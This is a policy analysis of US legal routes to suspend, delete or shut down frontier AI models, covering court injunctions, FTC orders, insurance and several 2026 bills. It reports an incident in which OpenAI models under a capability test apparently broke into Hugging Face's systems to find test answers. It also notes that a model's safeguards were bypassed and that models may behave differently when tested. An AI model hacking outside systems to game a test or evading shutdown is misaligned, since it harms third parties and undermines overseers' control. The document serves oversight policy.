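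In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within days. The plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win the case, that without the order it would suffer harm money cannot repair, and that the order is fair to both sides and in the public interest. A credible threat of catastrophe would easily count as irreparable harm. Proving that the developer was probably breaking a law would be much harder, since the best evidence would be inside the company. The judge would also have to consider how the order would affect everyone who relies on the model.

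Another difficulty for private plaintiffs is that federal courts require them to face a concrete and imminent injury of their own. Someone who fears a disaster that threatens everyone equally may not qualify. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about whether anyone could sue before disaster struck. State attorneys general are better placed because public-nuisance law lets them act against a danger to the community, as California is trying to do in its suit against OpenAI.

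Developers would probably also invoke freedom of speech. In the Florida case, Character.AI argued that the mother wanted "sweeping relief that would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech", according to slides from George Mason University (2026). That defence is stronger for a chatbot's conversations than for an agent that breaks into computers.

Courts have shut down a popular technology before. Record companies sued Napster, a service for sharing music files, in December 1999. In July 2000, a judge ordered it to stop sharing their songs, but an appeals court suspended the order two days later. Napster's file-sharing network went offline in July 2001, 19 months after the suit began. The record companies had a clear legal violation and millions of examples of it, but an official who wanted to stop an unsafe AI model before it hurt anyone would have neither.

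### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has gone further and made companies destroy their algorithms. It first did so in 2019 in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. In three later cases, companies agreed to similar orders:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to do |
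|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | The photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Delete the photos and the facial-recognition models it had built with them |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its diet app for children collected their data without parents' consent | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million |
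| Rite Aid (2023) | The pharmacy chain's facial recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years |

In the first two cases, the FTC reasoned that a company should not keep what it had made from data it had no right to use. That reasoning gives the agency little power over a dangerous model whose developer obtained its data lawfully. Rite Aid is a more useful precedent because, as a Lawfare podcast explains, the alleged wrong was unfair use of the technology, not data collection.

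The FTC could also argue that releasing an unsafe frontier model is an unfair practice. The law defines an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the agency does not have to wait for a disaster, and it can ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is about to break the law. In theory, the FTC could therefore already seek to have a frontier model withdrawn or deleted on safety grounds.

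An FTC case to make a frontier developer delete its model would be very ambitious. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete anything. Rite Aid could run its pharmacies without facial recognition, whereas a frontier developer would be defending its main product and would certainly appeal. The developer would point to the benefits for its millions of users, and the FTC would have to show that they were outweighed by a harm that was likely but had not yet happened.

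The agency does not seem eager to try. In December 2025, it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. A commission with different members might decide differently, but developers now have little reason to expect a deletion order over safety.

### Insurers as gatekeepers

An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect a developer's safeguards, charge careless companies more, and refuse to cover the worst ones. If the law required developers to have insurance before training or releasing a frontier model, a refusal would stop the developer without any official having to decide whether its model was safe.

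The United States already regulates nuclear power partly through compulsory insurance. To keep its licence, a large reactor's operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and the industry jointly backs a further pool of more than $15 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can enforce this requirement because it controls the licence. Compulsory insurance for AI would need a regulator with similar power, so it would be a form of licensing in which private companies made many of the decisions.

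Insurance also makes developers more careful only if insurers can tell which developers are careful. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe a company's precautions and to weaken them when they can't. If insurers can't observe precautions, a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one and no longer risks its own money. Insurers usually judge risks from past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help if developers shared the results with insurers.

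The largest risks would still exceed the available cover. If the developer in the earlier example had to carry $1 trillion of insurance, an accurate premium would be about $10 billion a year, assuming the 1 per cent risk was annual. That is twice its expected payment without insurance, but only a fifth of the expected harm. Probably no one could sell such a policy, since the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, was only about $700 billion in 2025.

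Insurers have so far been more inclined to avoid AI risks than to police them. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. A few specialists are beginning to insure and police AI risks. AIUC, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for companies that pass. But this market mostly serves businesses that use AI, and it does not cover catastrophes.

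No American law requires frontier developers to carry this kind of insurance, so an insurer's refusal to cover a developer has not stopped it from operating. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at up to $300 million, and suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay future claims. A developer that insures itself does not need an outside insurer's approval. Large customers could insist on outside cover, but they would mainly want protection against their own losses.

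### How much of an apex sanction liability can replace

Lawsuits can provide some of the deterrence of an apex sanction. They work best for harms that victims can trace to one developer and that the developer could afford to pay for. Some of the pressure comes before any verdict, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Emails from the social media cases have come up in legislative hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*. A developer that expects outsiders to read its safety discussions has a reason to take those discussions seriously, though it may also tell staff to write less down.

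Liability can rarely stop a developer from operating before it causes harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant before anyone was hurt, but a court could do the same to a developer only if someone with the right to sue already had the evidence and could connect it to a violation of the law. Even California, which could subpoena OpenAI, did not sue until almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

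## Proposals for a statutory power to license, suspend or shut down

In June 2026, American officials had to stretch export law to take two models offline. Several proposals would give them a statutory power designed for this purpose. Some would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Others would let developers proceed without permission but allow an official to stop them in an emergency.

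The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make government testing a condition of releasing an advanced model. Two House bills followed on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after an incident. The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with sponsors from both parties, would require the largest developers to hire outside verifiers and would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model. Anthropic (2026) had published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June.

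| | Risk Evaluation Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer does not take part in federal testing | An incident has occurred outside structured testing | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A missing or poor evaluation, or one that finds a significant catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Nobody; the ban is automatic | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
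| Reach | Release outside the company | Running a model and giving users access | Development, deployment and internal use | Deployment |
| Procedure | None set out | Reconsideration by the secretary; appeals court | Notice unless too urgent; hearing; court review of final orders | Several options, including fast-track lawsuits |
| Duration | Until the developer takes part | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Until the developer corrects the violation |
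| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison | Fines that rise with revenue and repetition |

### Permission before training or release

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered licences for both developing and deploying frontier models. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where weaker measures looked inadequate, because licensing could burden developers far more than the risk justified.

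A deployment licence lets officials test a finished model. But it comes too late if someone steals the model's weights or the model escapes while its developer is testing it. A development licence could prevent both, but officials would have to judge the model before it existed, based on the company's plans, security and earlier models.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that only the largest projects should need approval, first before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. American regulators already approve drugs and aircraft this way, based on tests that show the product is safe. The paper lists reliable testing among the main difficulties, along with deciding what a model must achieve before release. Both are harder for AI than for drugs. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but a model might do something catastrophic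 only in rare conditions, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Hadfield (2026) proposes a registration regime that would make it illegal to supply an unregistered model. Registration is usually a lighter duty than licensing, because the company provides information and officials have little to decide. A ban on supply could turn registration into an apex sanction, but only if officials could refuse or cancel it on safety grounds. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal register without that power, much like New York's. The fine for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, but OpenAI would earn that in less than half a minute at its 2025 revenue.

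Of the three bills, the Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to licensing. It would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model.

The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, though. A developer whose model did badly would get a formal report on the risks and could still release it. The ban therefore applies to a company that hides its model from the government, but not to one that cooperates fully and then ignores the results. It also doesn't cover internal use. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have wanted to gather evidence before setting rules. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including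 recommendations on licensing, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

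Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI (2026) then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted research access to it. The company said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The difference would matter under any law whose reporting deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident.

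OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, and both congressmen cited the breach as a reason to act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) also linked the two. But the bill text on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the breach explains the attention the bill received better than its contents.

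### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. They could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking these rules.

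A covered incident is one of four things:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended behavior by a system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a developer or operator loses control of a system

After determining that an incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, including a full shutdown. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 averaged about $36 million a day, so the maximum fine would have taken more than half of it. After 20 days, fines at that rate would exceed the largest single fine that the European Commission could impose on a company with that revenue.

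The bill lets officials use part of the enforcement pyramid within a single emergency, since they could order a developer to slow a model down or disable one of its abilities before shutting it off. But any such order would depend on what the model had done. Even if a developer had ignored warnings for months, officials could not issue an order until an incident occurred. Brad Carson, a supporter of the bill from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the power as covering a deployed system that "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill mentions credible risk only when describing the shutdown measures a developer should have ready.

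### Whether the bill would have covered the breach

Lieu and Moran said their kill switch bill addresses two recent events, the Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities that led the Commerce Department to use export law against Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but the bill may not have covered either event.

The main obstacle to using the emergency power for the breach is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied to everything they did. Officials could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment",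 which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable case. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also concluded that an identical breach would not appear to trigger the power.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Researchers provoke bad behavior in the laboratory to study it, and developers might test less if every example could lead to a shutdown order. Congress could still protect this testing by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

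The bill's coverage test is also a problem because it could apply to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. A company is covered if it makes a "covered technology" available to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The technology must have used computing power worth more than $100 million. If officials test each model separately, the prototype is not covered because OpenAI never offered it to anyone, and GPT-5.6 Sol is not covered because it earned nothing in 2025. Every new model would then escape the bill in its first year, when its developer knows least about it. If officials test the models together, OpenAI clearly qualifies, and an order could probably reach the prototype as well.

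The second reading makes more sense. Homeland Security could confirm it, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions every year. The department has no such duty for the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would probably need to amend the testing exclusion.

Officials would also have to show what kind of incident the breach was. Nothing made public suggests that it killed anyone or did $100 million of damage, so they would probably call it a loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which was the goal it had given them, and only their methods were unauthorized. The definition also mentions systems that alter safety restrictions without permission, which would help the officials' case.

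The bill is even less suited to the June dispute with Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported that the model had killed people, caused serious damage or escaped control, so Homeland Security would have had no incident on which to base an order.

### Who could halt a model under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the organizations that check developers, rather than the developers themselves. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these licensed verifiers.

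A verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. This is harder than the task Illinois has given its auditors, who will only check whether a company follows its framework. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier would have to weigh, for example, the value of faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. A very useful model could pass even if a less useful model with the same level of risk would fail.

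The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on that response. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to follow the recommendations. It sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government, but not for rejecting the verifier's recommendations.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of the model, even before receiving a verifier's report. One official could therefore halt a model's training as well as its sale. Neither the European Commission nor the Commerce Department under export law has a clear power to do that. The emergency power has no revenue threshold, so it would cover a start-up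 that had trained a frontier model but sold nothing.

The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale that the state laws cover. Read literally, this means the risk from a model that is dangerous now counts as "present", even if the harm may be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must add a further requirement, and a court might agree. The court's interpretation would determine whether the power covers only a few emergencies or any model with inadequate safeguards.

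The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary thought there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of the order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings.

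The order could apply to only one group of users or one use of the model, or it could allow the model to run only with certain safeguards. It would also have to state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Commerce gave Anthropic no such published criteria in June. Under these rules, a developer could end a suspension by meeting the stated conditions, as Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator should allow.

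An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by making small changes. Wilfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison, on top of the daily fines.

The July breach would have been easier to handle under this bill. The bill treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt or it happens during a test. OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Commerce would still have needed to find a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage before suspending the prototype. It seems arguable that a model that had broken into another company's systems without human direction posed such a risk, but the facts made public so far do not settle it.

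The emergency power also leaves a gap because, like the power in the AI Kill Switch Act, it can be used against danger but not against defiance alone. If a developer ignored its published framework for a year without creating any imminent risk, the secretary could not suspend its work. The developer would instead face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply. A year of violations could therefore cost up to $365 million, close to the European maximum for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Fines of that size would supply much of the middle of the enforcement pyramid, which the United States now lacks.

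### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

On 10 June, two days before Commerce took Anthropic's models offline, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block unsafe models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airliners and argued that a qualified third party should test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei had earlier favoured transparency laws because he thought binding rules written before the risks were clear would be poorly targeted, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough.

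OpenAI published a proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an outside evaluator could not block deployment under OpenAI's plan.

Anthropic's framework describes its enforcement measures as options for lawmakers to combine. Under one of them, an agency could act only if the developer had not published its required reports, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger. It could fine the developer or stop it from deploying new models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use.

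Withholding permission to deploy new models is closer to the suspension layer in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid than either House bill's emergency order is. A developer that skipped an evaluation would lose permission to deploy its next model until it did the evaluation. The agency would not have to prove that disaster was near. The sanction would also hurt developers, because they depend on new releases.

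However, these remedies cover only deployment. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never going to be deployed, so banning its release would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic's framework does ask developers to assess the risks of internal models, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the breach under the framework, just as it had none under California's SB 53.

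### Protecting developers from political abuse

Officials who can block a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples under the current arrangement. A president could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics before they approved its release.

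Adam Conner, who wrote the article, still thinks the president may need a clear power to restrict models temporarily. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review as safeguards, and possibly to add a congressional override.

The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to publish final orders, with secrets redacted. Commerce would not have to publish provisional orders, but Congress would get a copy within three days. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it, and would not require publication of the order itself.

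The FRONTIER Act is weak on court review. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. Until then, the developer could ask only for a hearing, which an officer chosen by the commerce secretary could run. At that hearing, Commerce would have to show its evidence and justify the order. Commerce could still shut down a developer for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the case. The June export order lasted 18 days, so a shutdown of that length under the Act could begin and end without ordinary court review.

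The shorter AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point. A developer could challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington as soon as it received one, although the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court first. In an emergency, the agency could act at once, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. That seems the best compromise, because the July attack lasted about two and a half days and even a fast lawsuit could have come too late. Federal judges already work under a similar limit, since a restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

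Neither House bill includes a congressional override, and one would be hard to design. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone, but must pass a bill that the president can veto. A president who supported a shutdown would presumably veto any attempt to end it, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both houses. A stronger safeguard would make a long suspension expire unless Congress voted to continue it.

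Another protection in the FRONTIER Act would prevent officials from choosing a more convenient law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could give a different reason, as Commerce did when its June letter to Anthropic referred to foreign military intelligence. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk had also been a substantial part of the motive.

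Procedures cannot guarantee fair treatment when a political appointee makes the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must consult the new under secretary but can overrule that official. Anthropic's proposal that equally capable models must meet the same standards would at least give a developer a specific argument to make in court. Existing law also gives developers partial protection, because a judge can overturn an arbitrary decision, and treating two similar companies differently without explanation is good evidence of arbitrariness.

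### Capture and established companies

Other critics worry that the industry will control the regulator. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared his plan to innovative drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market. It argued that open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, would suffer most.

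The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework, which would also bind Anthropic, would cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, and the FRONTIER Act's verification duty starts at a much higher level. These points address the complaint about start-ups fairly well. They do less for open-source developers, because a regulator cannot recall downloaded weights and would have good reason to intervene before release, when it has the least evidence. That is a real disadvantage for these developers, but it arises because their releases are irreversible, and it would exist under any rule that seriously addressed the risk.

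Developers could also capture the verifiers. A company that chooses its own verifier may pick a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifiers, but it requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. However, the Act also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

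Commerce would have to police these verifiers, write most of the detailed rules within 180 days and review incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for giving so many duties to an office it hardly describes. The bill mentions the new under secretary's appointment only in its list of definitions.

### Free speech and lost innovation

A developer could argue that its model's answers are speech and that an order to stop them is censorship. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a board that had to approve films before they were shown, the Supreme Court held that such a system must provide prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the censor. If judges treated models like films, the 45 days without ordinary court review could be the FRONTIER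 Act's most vulnerable feature.

The government would reply that it was regulating what a model can do, such as break into computers, not the opinions it expresses. This argument is strongest for narrow orders, because disabling a model's hacking abilities would affect little speech, while shutting down a chatbot that millions of people use to read and write would affect a great deal. Emergency orders also look less like film censorship than requiring approval before every release does, because they let developers publish without asking first.

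The strength of the innovation objection also depends on how the power is designed. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that rules can discourage useful work. In a hypothetical case, a developer that releases four models a year would lose 120 days a year to waiting if each release needed a 30-day approval. If officials instead had an emergency power and used it on one release in 50, for 45 days each time, the average loss would be 3.6 days a year.

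Despite its drawbacks, prior approval can be worthwhile when a mistake would be irreversible, because it checks every model, while an emergency power only helps if officials notice the danger in time. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that brakes allow cars to go fast, and that customers will likewise trust AI systems that someone can control. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, but it is still a supporter's prediction. A badly judged shutdown could reduce trust, since businesses may hesitate to depend on a model that officials could switch off overnight.

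### Prospects in Congress and in Britain

None of the three bills appears close to becoming law. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. All three bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, and notes that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly. Both House bills already have sponsors from both parties.

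President Trump would still have to sign a bill, unless Congress could override his veto. His June executive order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, so he seems more likely to accept an emergency power than a requirement for approval before every release. The FRONTIER Act would give his commerce secretary clearer authority than export law does, but it would also limit how he could use other laws against developers. Negotiators might drop that limit from a new version, which would make the bill easier for the president to accept but also easier to abuse.

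Britain has chosen to seek international agreement before passing its own law. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

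Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for putting the principles first, because the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, and a British law could not stop those companies from training them. But international principles do not give any official the power to issue an order. If Britain waits for other countries to agree, its regulators will have no new power in the meantime to stop a model, even one trained or run in Britain.

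## Whether a shutdown power could and would be used

Even if Congress passed one of these bills, developers would still wonder whether officials could make a shutdown order work and would be willing to issue one. In the earlier example of a developer tempted to skip a safety test, the threat of a $1 billion suspension was enough only if the developer expected officials to use it in at least 40 per cent of the cases they detected. Congress cannot create that expectation by statute alone, because it depends on practical matters such as where the model is running, how many people need it and whether officials would notice the danger in time.

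### What an order could stop

| Where the model is | What an order could stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own computers | All customers' access, within hours | The weights, and staff use unless the order covers it |
| Only inside the company | Staff use, if officials can check | The weights, which a few chips could run |
| On several cloud providers' computers | Access through every provider that obeys | Any copies of the weights that providers hold |
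| Anywhere, because the weights are public | Official downloads, large hosting services and the next release | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

The June export order was an easy case. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm on a Friday and switched off both models within hours. Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Anthropic's models on its own cloud, also cut them off, telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Restoring access took longer. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft were still restoring it on theirs.

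The cloud shutdown was quick because Anthropic cooperated. If a developer refused, officials would have to order each cloud provider to stop running the model, and in June Commerce had written only to Anthropic. A provider with its own copy of the weights might be able to keep the model running. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises developers to keep control over access to their models and to take care when partners have access to the weights. But cloud providers also give officials another way to stop a model, since a provider that complies with an order can cut off an uncooperative developer.

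Internal use is much harder to police. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. Officials could probably notice that a company was still training a huge model after an order to stop, but they could easily miss a small group of staff using a finished one. Even a company that had deleted every copy of its model would struggle to prove it, because the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A regulator would need regular inspections to be sure that OpenAI's prototype, for example, stayed deactivated.

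An order also has to apply to the right stage of a model's life, because a ban on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, running a model, and post-training (further training to improve a finished model).

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order can do even less. O'Brien and his co-authors consider their own measures largely unenforceable for such models. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht adds that users can train the safeguards out. Officials could still press the large hosting services to drop the model, which would stop many casual users who lack the hardware to run it themselves, but a criminal group or a foreign government could buy that hardware.

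Even a completely effective order only gains time, because other developers will learn to build similar models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. In two years, a rival could match today's best model with a ninth of the computing power at the slowest rate, or less than a three-thousandth at the fastest.

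### How the June outage affected customers

Two days after the June order, more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies, including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift it. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to look for flaws and test their defences. She warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards workarounds that are harder to see.

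The government cut off some of its own staff too. A week after the order, some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) learned that they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions (Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026)). The teams that attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses reportedly lost access. Allied countries' cyber capabilities also suffered, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If Europe did that, a future American order would affect fewer users.

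Most of these accounts come from people who wanted the models back, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total cost. The disruption was probably mild compared with what a later shutdown could cause. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few businesses can have built anything important on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. IsDown, which tracks outages, classed the disruption at Amazon as minor.

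### Dependence and the comparison with banks

In 2008, governments rescued large banks because they feared that letting them fail would bring down the rest of the economy. Fear of the consequences also made American officials reluctant to use their legal power to punish large banks. In 2012, prosecutors deferred criminal charges against HSBC over money laundering, and the following year the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them.

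Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, was worried about investment in AI and asked in August whether the technology was becoming too big to fail (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*). The largest technology companies have committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI spending, much of it financed by debt and by deals in which chipmakers, cloud providers and developers invest in one another. A long shutdown of one leading developer could therefore hurt even lenders and suppliers that have never used its models.

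Customers' reliance on the service is a separate problem, and so far a smaller one than with banks. A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's the same day, whereas a failed bank's creditors can't recover their money by opening an account elsewhere. Switching will be harder for companies that have built their work around one model's abilities, and it would be impossible if officials found a danger common to all the leading models and had to stop them together.

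The more customers rely on a model, the stronger the evidence officials need to justify shutting it down. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model could do $100 billion of damage, and that suspending it would remove the danger but cost its customers $2 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 2 per cent. If customers relied on the model so heavily that suspending it cost them $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 20 per cent. Officials will seldom have evidence that strong about a danger nobody has seen before.

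Government policy may add to the reluctance. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the United States to give AI companies the same status as power grids and water systems. The lead agency would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the head of that department would also decide when to shut a model down. The department would then be responsible both for keeping models running and for switching them off. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it, and classes that dependence as difficult to reverse.

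### Economic weight, China and stopping one firm

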